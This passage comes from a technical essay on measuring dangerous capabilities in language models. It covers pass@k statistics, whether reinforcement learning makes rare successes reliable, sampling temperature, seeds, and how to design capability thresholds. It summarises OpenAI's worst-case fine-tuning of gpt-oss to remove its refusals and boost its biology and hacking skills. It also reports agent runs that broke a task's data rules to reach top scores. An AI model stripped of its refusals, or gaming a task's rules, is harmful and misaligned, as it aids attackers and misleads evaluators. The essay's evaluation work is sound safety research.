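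The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success, called pass@8, is 57% for a task with a 10% success rate, 8% at 1% and 0.8% at 0.1%. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts therefore produces plenty of successes for this kind of training to use, and each improvement makes the next group more likely to contain one. This is a good theoretical reason to take rare successes seriously.

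### Models before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 450 steps on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH.

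| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, new | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, new | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Training made successes much more frequent, but many solutions that the model could reach stayed rare. The trained model solved new Omni-MATH problems in only 28% of attempts on average, while the original model could solve 69% of them at least once in 256 attempts. Training closed 31% of the gap between the original pass@1 and pass@256 on those problems, and 68% on MATH500. These averages don't show what happened to problems that started at a success rate of exactly 10%, which would directly test Anthropic's assumption.

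On Omni-MATH, pass@1 rose by 33 percentage points on the problems used in training but by only 18 on new ones. The extra gain on practised problems is of little use to someone planning a single attack, because anyone who can automatically check attempts at that attack will already have succeeded during training. Without such a check, training is worthwhile only if the improvement carries over to new targets.

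The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

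Yue and colleagues concluded that this training helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and tends to narrow the range of problems it can solve. But in their comparison of six training algorithms, one called Reinforce++ was still ahead of the original model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets, though by less than a percentage point.

If a trained model does reliably only what the original did occasionally, then counting rare successes towards capability thresholds will reveal dangerous abilities before training makes them dependable. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training fixed 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had answered wrongly when it always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, the original model solved these problems in 24% of attempts on average, and it solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts.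 Eight attempts would have revealed 78% of them.

However, that experiment starts from the problems that training fixed. It doesn't show how many other problems the model solved occasionally before training and still failed afterward. An evaluator who has seen one success in ten attempts needs to know that number too.

### Cases in which training adds new abilities

Other researchers have trained models that stayed ahead of their starting models at every number of attempts tested. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a trained 7B model was about 10% ahead on programming problems at every number of attempts tested from 1 to 1,024. Its successor, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), reports a lead on competition mathematics that shrank from 8.3% at eight attempts to 1.2% at 128, while the lead on one programming test was still 5% at 128.

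*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the shrinking lead to guessing, which is easier in that competition because the answers are whole numbers of at most three digits. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar objection. Its manual checks found that an untrained 32B model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so it proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

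Guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and 24 of the problems had at least one valid solution. The original models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. The disagreement about programming must have other causes, such as different starting models and training methods.

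Model size and subject probably matter too. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reproduced Yue and colleagues' pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME at every *k* tested. On a logic puzzle that was probably less common in the original training data, both the 7B and 32B models became able to solve new problems. The same paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings, which makes small differences between curves hard to interpret.

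Agents that use tools might gain more from training, since they can learn to combine steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B agent to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the number it could solve within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81, with five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. With very few attempts, the trained and original agents did about equally well, so training had not made rare successes frequent here.

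Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a much clearer case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A 4B model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because there were no successes to learn from.

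The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After this training produced occasional complete solutions, they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose suddenly to almost 100%. An evaluator who had tested the original model with ten attempts per puzzle, or even 128, would have had no warning of this rise.

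According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the outcome depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task. Training mostly improves consistency where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. That fits most of these results, but an evaluator would need to measure closeness by something other than complete successes, such as the share of test cases passed, which was used for the puzzles.

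### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how far such training could raise the model's dangerous abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests, and then trained it separately for biology and hacking.

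For biology, they rewarded gpt-oss for correct answers to expert questions and let it browse the web. They also used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Scores rose substantially on many tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three.

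Training for hacking achieved much less. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It then took a separate set written for professionals, and its pass@12 on that set rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The hacking scores are a poor measure of whether rare successes became frequent, because they are pass@12. If training raised the success rate on an exercise from 20% to 60%, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to almost 100%. The scores are more informative about very rare successes. If the success rate rose from 5% to 50%, pass@12 would rise from 46% to almost 100%, so the small overall change suggests that few exercises improved that much. Comparing pass@1 before and after training would have tested the claim more directly.

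Wallace and colleagues give reasons why the hacking gains were small. gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too early. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent, and that training had probably captured the easier improvements. For the same reason, a 10% success rate may be harder to raise in a model that has been through a developer's full training than in an untrained one.

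### Why pass@k is a poor forecast of training

Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can achieve after training. They give no proof, but simple examples and the experiments above support both claims.

Two tasks can have the same 10% success rate, and so the same pass@10 of 65%, for different reasons. On the first, the model knows the right method but chooses it only one time in ten. On the second, it has to guess a digit that changes at random before every attempt. Training could make the model choose the right method nearly every time, but it can't raise the accuracy of its guesses above 10%. Predicting the effect of training from pass@k therefore requires some knowledge of why the model succeeded. The transcript of a successful attempt may show whether the model used a method it could repeat.

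Training can also raise a model's success rate above its original pass@k. A task with a 1% success rate has a pass@10 of about 10%, yet training might raise the success rate to 90%. Sun and colleagues achieved an increase starting from no successes. Information from outside the model can have a similar effect. When Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on the written solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, it did better than the original small model at every number of attempts.

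Hints are another source of outside information. Le and colleagues describe showing the model the first half of a correct solution when a problem is too hard, so that some attempts succeed and training can proceed. Much of the benefit disappeared when they removed the hints. An alternative that reproduced the hints' effect inside the model raised the average pass@8 of two small models by 2.60% and 2.21%. This alternative requires reference solutions for the practice problems, which an attacker may not have.

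In their case study, Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, on 507 business tasks. Training raised the mean success rate in all five groups of tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points, without significantly changing pass@5 or pass@20. Yet the observed success rate fell on 126 of the tasks. Some of these declines were probably noise, but training can raise the average success rate while making success on particular tasks rarer.

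### Longer attempts and better software

Someone who can't train a model may still be able to raise its success rate by giving each attempt more resources. Zhai and colleagues distinguish this from retrying by using a measure called pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with at most *T* rounds of tool use each. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director needs one search to identify the director and another to find the nationality. A second search could make the question easy, but with only one search per attempt, the agent would have to remember or guess the rest, however many attempts it made.

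Likewise, an evaluation that stops each attempt too early may record no successes on a task that the model could complete with a larger budget. Zhai and colleagues' results also show that longer attempts eventually stop helping. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, scores levelled off after two rounds.

Better software around the model has had mixed results. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next actions in the hacking exercises and choose the best one. They also trained it on successful transcripts from another OpenAI model. Neither method raised scores by more than four percentage points. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help on a multiple-choice biology test. But Wei and colleagues had tested methods that needed little computation and found that they helped a weaker model considerably on high school exercises. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge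 that their software was basic and that other researchers have had more success with agents that delegate work to subagents.

Extra attempts would have helped gpt-oss, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to its scores on the professional hacking exercises:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *α* accounts for attempts that tend to fail together, which makes each additional attempt less useful. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts, about 30 times the 12 used for the published scores. This is an extrapolation, and the formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every exercise. If it could never solve some of them, reaching 75% could take many more attempts or might be impossible.

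### Who could raise the success rate

Anyone who claims that rare successes can become frequent has to specify who would make the improvements. The entries below are inferences from what each improvement requires.

| Person | More computing and better software | Training to remove refusals | Training for a dangerous domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief of the weights | Yes, on their own processors | Yes | With expertise, practice tasks and enough money |
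| User of an open model | Yes | Yes, or by downloading an altered version | Same as a thief, or by downloading an altered version |
| Ordinary customer | Yes, within the service's limits | Generally no | Generally no |

The last column can be expensive because training consists of many attempts. Zhai and colleagues' agent made about 16,000 during training, and Yue and colleagues' 450-step mathematics training run used about 460,000. At $40.18 per attempt, the price of Irregular's network challenge, 16,000 attempts would cost about $640,000 and 460,000 about $18.5 million. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in 2023, 16,000 would cost $16 million. An attacker with their own processors might pay less, and could train the model on shorter tasks in the hope that the skills carry over. Still, training that is cheap for short mathematics problems may be too expensive for attacks that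 take hours.

If one person pays to train an open model further and publishes the result, everyone else can use it. Wallace and colleagues note that, for many open models, people have already published altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. A novice who couldn't train a model can download one of these, so the developer should judge an open model by what its most capable users could turn it into. For a model that customers can use only through a monitored service, the success rate with good software and a realistic budget is more relevant. If the developer also fears theft of the weights, it should use a success rate measured after further training to decide how well to protect them.

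Developers can measure that rate directly instead of inferring it from one success in ten. They can train a copy of the model on practice tasks, as OpenAI did, and test how often it succeeds on new ones in a single attempt. They also need to repeat the measurement after ordinary training, because Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities can improve as a by-product of harmless work in science or cybersecurity.

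## How temperature, seeds and shared causes change the count

An evaluator can change how often a model succeeds by adjusting the temperature, without further training. A higher temperature can raise pass@k while lowering the average success rate, so two laboratories could test the same model on the same tasks at different temperatures and reach different conclusions. The counts also depend on chance in sampling and on anything all the attempts share.

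### What temperature does

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token *i* a score, *z*ᵢ. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows them. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

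Suppose a test has two tasks. On both, the tokens A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each begins a different approach. Only approach A solves the first task, and only approach B solves the second.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Mean success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 49% | 86% | 12% |
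| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 45% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 41% | 99% | 0.06% |

At temperature zero, the model makes the same attempt ten times, so all three counts are equal. As the temperature rises, the model tries approach B often enough to solve the second task at least once in ten attempts, but it also fails the first task more often. The mean falls slightly, and pass^10 falls sharply.

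Real models can behave similarly. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, on the 164 programming problems from the Codex study. At the first temperature listed, its pass@1 and pass@5 were both 45.7%. At a later setting, pass@5 rose to 59.6% while pass@1 fell to 40.2%. At the last setting, pass@5 dropped to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%, so extra randomness helps only up to a point.

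### Why the best temperature can depend on *k*

Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reported that the combination of prompt and temperature that gave Codex its best pass@1 put it 16 percentage points below the baseline at pass@10 and 43 points below at pass@100.

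Chen and colleagues suggested that higher temperatures help because the samples are more varied. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows why this explanation is incomplete. On a single task, pass@k rises whenever *p* rises, so the temperature with the highest *p* is best for every *k*. The best temperature for a whole test can change with *k* only because different tasks favour different temperatures. Every task counts equally when the model gets one attempt, but with many attempts it will solve the easy tasks anyway, so the hard ones determine which temperature gives the better score.

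In one of Jeong's examples, half the tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.60 − 0.30*T* at temperature *T*, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.25 + 0.15*T*. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. In another example, the best temperature falls from 1 to 0.72 as attempts increase from one to three. The Codex pattern, in which the best temperature rises with the number of attempts, is therefore common but not mathematically necessary.

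In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success on individual questions changes with temperature. They tested four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the model either always succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at zero, improved up to a single peak and then declined.

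Some questions in the second group were easy. The model's most probable answer was wrong, but a little randomness was enough to produce a correct one. An evaluator who tested only at temperature zero would record no ability on these questions, although a user at an ordinary temperature would often succeed.

Orly and colleagues also calculated that the choice of temperature matters most for questions the model needs roughly *k* attempts to solve. For ten attempts, their formula implies questions with a success probability of about 2% to 27% per attempt. Within ten attempts, the model will almost always solve much easier questions and almost never solve much harder ones, whatever the temperature. An evaluator who uses pass@10 should therefore choose the temperature that works best for questions in this range.

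### Reasoning models and fixed temperatures

Current reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and developers generally recommend running them at a fairly high temperature. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0. Providers of closed models often fix the temperature, so an evaluator can't tune it for each *k* as Chen and colleagues did.

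The Codex pattern is weaker in reasoning models whose temperature researchers can adjust. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that pass@k was similar across temperatures when *k* was small, but differed more by 1,024 attempts. The best temperature varied by question, and higher temperatures had no consistent advantage. Qwen3-4B solved four more of the 30 mathematics problems in AIME 2025 (13.3 percentage points) when its attempts were spread over several temperatures instead of all using the default of 0.6. Orly and colleagues found that such mixtures usually perform only modestly better than a single temperature chosen for the right *k*.

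A higher temperature can also raise the mean. On a simple scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of software faults at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. On the scaffold used in its training, the figures were 34.4% and 19.2%. Devstral-2, another coding model, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. DeepSWE-preview probably did worse at zero because its developers had trained it to work with random sampling.

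For a test with about ten attempts, the recommended temperature is therefore a reasonable choice. A developer who wants to know what someone who stole the model's weights could do with thousands of attempts should try several temperatures, since the thief can use any setting. Tests of a service with a fixed temperature should use the provider's setting, since customers can't change it.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical results

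A model at temperature zero can produce different text from the same prompt, although in theory it always produces the same text, because rounding errors can change which token has the highest score. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

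In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that identical requests can get different outputs mainly because the server's batch size varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions behind each token's score. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen and therefore everything the model writes afterwards. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which calculations can finish in a different order each time, but the company argued that this is usually not the main cause.

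Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a task in Django, a web framework. At temperature zero, the attempts were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

Setting the temperature to zero made attempts diverge later but did not stop them from diverging. For DeepSWE-preview on the simple scaffold, the median pair of attempts diverged at token 56 instead of token 5. For Qwen3-32B on that scaffold, the standard deviation of the benchmark score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points at temperature zero.

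Retries can therefore help a great deal even at temperature zero. The study's largest gain from one attempt to five, 24.9 percentage points, occurred at temperature zero, with Devstral-2 on the R2E-Gym scaffold. An evaluator can't assume that one attempt at that setting shows everything that repeated attempts would.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Lowering the temperature can make results more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide written at Anthropic, advises against changing it for this purpose. Evaluators should lower it only if they want to know how the model behaves at the lower setting.

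Miller's first example is a true/false test in which the model answers each question with one token. At temperature zero, any success probability above 50% becomes 100%, and any below becomes 0%. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero therefore removes the randomness within each question, which repeated sampling could have averaged out, but increases the differences between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

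Lowering the temperature can change the average too. In a second example, the probabilities of a correct answer at temperature 1 are spread evenly from one third to 1, with a mean of 67%. At temperature 0, the mean rises to 75%. Miller recommends keeping the intended temperature and averaging several answers to each question, or reading the probability of the correct answer directly if that answer is a single token.

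In a test of dangerous abilities, this rounding would make the one-success count too low and the strict count too high. A task with a 30% success rate would drop to zero and disappear from the one-success count, while a task with a 60% rate would rise to 100% and pass the strict count. Success rates on long answers don't round so neatly, because a model can reach a correct solution by many routes, but the results of Orly and colleagues show the same split between tasks the model always solves and tasks it never solves.

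### How much the seed matters

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Reusing a seed can reproduce a result if the rest of the calculation is identical, but that result is still only one of many possible draws.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems. They report standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is probably a range (the gap between the highest and lowest scores), since the true standard deviation of a single run through 30 independent questions can't exceed 9.1 points. In their main results for AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the largest standard deviation is 8.9 points. With a standard deviation that large, a single run can occasionally differ from the model's true average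 by more than 15 points.

Other settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 percentage points. Changing top_p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters also changed scores by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. When they followed this practice, several published gains from reinforcement learning were no longer statistically significant.

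The seed can matter even more for pass@k. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B with eight attempts per problem and three seeds:

| Test | Seed | Mean success rate | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 42 | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 1024 | 20.4% | 33.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 65536 | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 42 | 35.0% | 53.3% |
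| AIME 2026 | 1024 | 35.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 65536 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, the mean varied by 6.7 percentage points across the three seeds and pass@8 by 16.7. If a developer required at least one success in eight attempts on half the problems, the model would meet that rule with one seed and miss it with the other two. On AIME 2026, the seed with the lowest mean had the highest pass@8. The results varied this much partly because each seed had only eight attempts per problem, the minimum for estimating pass@8.

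Agents can vary just as much on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

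The best run can be especially misleading. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those ten runs lowered the top score from 0.829 to 0.770. An evaluator who credits a model with its best result should first check how the model achieved it.

### When attempts share a cause

Random draws tend to average out over many attempts, but a cause that affects all the attempts together doesn't. In that case the formulas for pass@k and pass^k don't apply, because they require independent attempts. The table shows how much the counts can change even though the average success rate is 30% in every row.

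| What determines the result | Mean success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has its own 30% chance | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| The test environment works for all ten attempts or for none, with equal chances; when it works, each attempt has a 60% chance | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| One hidden cause decides all ten attempts | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Dependence between attempts also changes how much an evaluator can learn from a series of failures. If attempts are independent and the success rate is 30%, the chance of ten failures in a row is only 2.8%, so an evaluator who sees them can reasonably doubt that the rate is that high. If one hidden cause decides all ten outcomes, the chance is 70%, and the evaluator learns little more from ten failures than from one.

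A broken environment is the simplest shared cause. If a hacking task needs a server that failed to start, the model will fail every attempt, however capable it is. The evaluator can detect this by running a known solution in the same environment.

**Shared prompts.** *Beyond Pass@k* compares two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in the name the system prompt gave them. Each agent made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. One had a pass@5 of 0.988 and the other 0.793. The gap is equivalent to about two tasks, so it may partly be chance. But if the prompt caused it, more attempts with the worse prompt would not have closed it.

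A model may also misunderstand a task in the same way every time. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.10 in all three runs of a task, which suggests a consistent mistake rather than bad luck. Such attempts can still be statistically independent, with a success probability close to zero for that prompt, but an evaluator would be wrong to treat them as evidence about other prompts. Ten attempts with one prompt provide ten observations of how the model handles that wording, but only one of how its performance varies between wordings. This variation matters because an attacker who keeps failing can rephrase the request.

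Evaluators can reduce dependence between attempts by spreading them over several prompts, freshly built environments and different days. If results differ more between prompts, environments or days than within them, the attempts probably share a cause. Consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others doesn't prove dependence, since independent attempts at very easy and impossible tasks produce the same pattern.

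Tasks can share causes too. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and accounting for this tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. A suite of hacking tasks that all depend on one tool would likewise give a less certain score than the number of tasks suggests. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

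### Unit tests counted as attempts

Dependence is most extreme when a benchmark counts parts of one attempt as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* claims that some code benchmarks do this when they apply the pass@k formula. They set *n* to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) and *c* to the number of tests the program passed.

Suppose one program passes four of its ten checks and another passes two of five. With *k* = 5, the mistaken formula gives 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. But both programs fail most of their checks, so neither works. Each should be recorded as one attempt with no successes, which is too little data to estimate pass@5.

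In a simulation with eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave three artificial agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.13. The data were invented for the paper's own benchmark, so these figures show how large the error can be but not how common it is. A small trial with a real agent supports the underlying point. On five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden checks on average, but it fully solved only one task. A report on a capability threshold that used the 80% figure would greatly overstate what the agent had completed.

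### What a threshold report should state

A reader can't interpret a count without knowing which settings produced it:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, host, reasoning effort and test dates | A provider can change a hosted model or its servers during testing |
| Temperature and top_p, and whether the provider fixed them | They can change the mean, pass@k and pass^k in different directions |
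| *k*, the number of attempts per task, and any tuning of temperature for that *k* | The best setting for one attempt may be poor for a hundred |
| Prompts, scaffold, tools, and limits on tokens and time | A short limit can turn successes into failures |
| What the attempts shared, and what the evaluator reset between them | Shared causes make ten attempts worth fewer than ten |
| What counts as one attempt and as a success, and which attempts the evaluator discarded | Unit tests, crashes and rule-breaking can all distort the count |

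Evaluators sometimes can't supply all of this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but they couldn't control which build of a model the hosting services used for each request. Their code never used the seed numbers, which served only as labels. The evaluator can at least give the dates of the test and repeat part of it later to see whether the results have changed.

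Untested settings weaken a finding that a model is below a capability threshold more than a finding that it is above one. One success on a dangerous task, at a temperature users can choose, shows that the model can do the task at that setting. But a model that fails at one temperature with one prompt may still succeed with others. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to test a wider range of settings.

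## What ten attempts can and cannot show

Even with one prompt and one temperature, ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds at a task. If all ten fail, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts needs only a far lower rate to succeed.

### Success rates that fit the record

The 26% is the success rate at which the chance of ten failures in a row falls to 5%, a common cutoff for surprise. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound, because an evaluator who always calculates it this way will set the bound too low in at most 5% of tests. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a success rate of about 26%, at which ten new attempts would include at least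 one success about 95% of the time.

When the record contains both successes and failures, *p* has both a lower and an upper limit. After three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If *p* were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if *p* were 65%.

| Observed success rate | 95% range for *p* after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
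|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 26% | 0% to 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 5% to 18% |
| 30% | 7% to 65% | 21% to 40% |
| 50% | 19% to 81% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 55% to 99.7% | 82% to 95% |
| 100% | 74% to 100% | 97% to 100% |

The top and bottom rows give one-sided bounds. Ten successes in ten attempts leave as much uncertainty about a model's true success rate as ten failures do. A model that succeeds in all ten may have a true rate of 74%, although at that rate it would succeed ten times in a row only 5% of the time.

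Evaluators can miss this uncertainty if they use the usual formula for the standard error, the typical amount an estimate would vary if they repeated the test. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the formula gives zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, so a report might state a success rate of "0% ± 0%" after only ten failed attempts.

A small test is most likely to miss what a determined attacker could achieve when successes are rare. A model with a 1% success rate fails all ten attempts about 90% of the time, but someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

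To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 10%, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row. The number rises to 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In general, after *n* failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Irregular's network challenge cost $40.18 per run, and at that price 299 runs of a single task would cost about $12,000.

Combining failures across many tasks limits only the model's average success rate. If a model fails all ten attempts on each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures put the upper bound on that average at about 1%. The upper bound for any one task is still 26%, so the model could already be dangerous on one of them despite failing all ten attempts.

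### How luck affects a one-in-ten rule

Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model tested on five tasks reached the threshold if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on three of them. The table shows how often a model would reach the threshold if its true success rate were the same on every task.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
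|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model with a true rate of 10% passes exactly three tasks 34% of the time, exactly four 31% of the time and all five 12% of the time. It therefore meets the threshold in 77% of tests and falls short in almost a quarter. Two teams testing it independently would reach opposite verdicts 36% of the time. A model with a true rate of 6.7% has an even chance of meeting the threshold, although the rule's name might suggest that the dividing line is at 10%.

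A developer could reduce missed warnings by requiring only two tasks out of five. The model with a 10% rate would then meet the threshold 95% of the time, but a model with a 2% rate would also meet it 23% of the time instead of 5%. Using more tasks reduces both missed warnings and false alarms. With 50 tasks and a pass mark of 25, the model with a 10% rate meets the threshold about 99% of the time, and a model with a 5% rate meets it about 10% of the time instead of 32%.

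The one-success count is especially sensitive to luck. On a task with a 10% success rate, the mean from ten attempts has a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 33 points for an estimate of pass@5 from the same attempts and 48 points for pass@10. With 100 attempts, the standard error for pass@10 falls to about 12 points.

### More attempts or more tasks

An average score is uncertain because tasks differ in difficulty and because attempts at the same task differ in outcome. Miller separates these two sources. If an evaluator makes *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of the average score is:

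(variance between tasks + average variance between attempts / *K*) / *n*

Adding tasks reduces the whole variance, but adding attempts per task reduces only the second term in the brackets. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6. Miller calculates that, compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

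The table applies this example to an evaluator who can afford 50 attempts.

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 10 attempts each | 14.1 percentage points |
| 10 tasks, 5 attempts each | 10.8 |
| 25 tasks, 2 attempts each | 8.2 |
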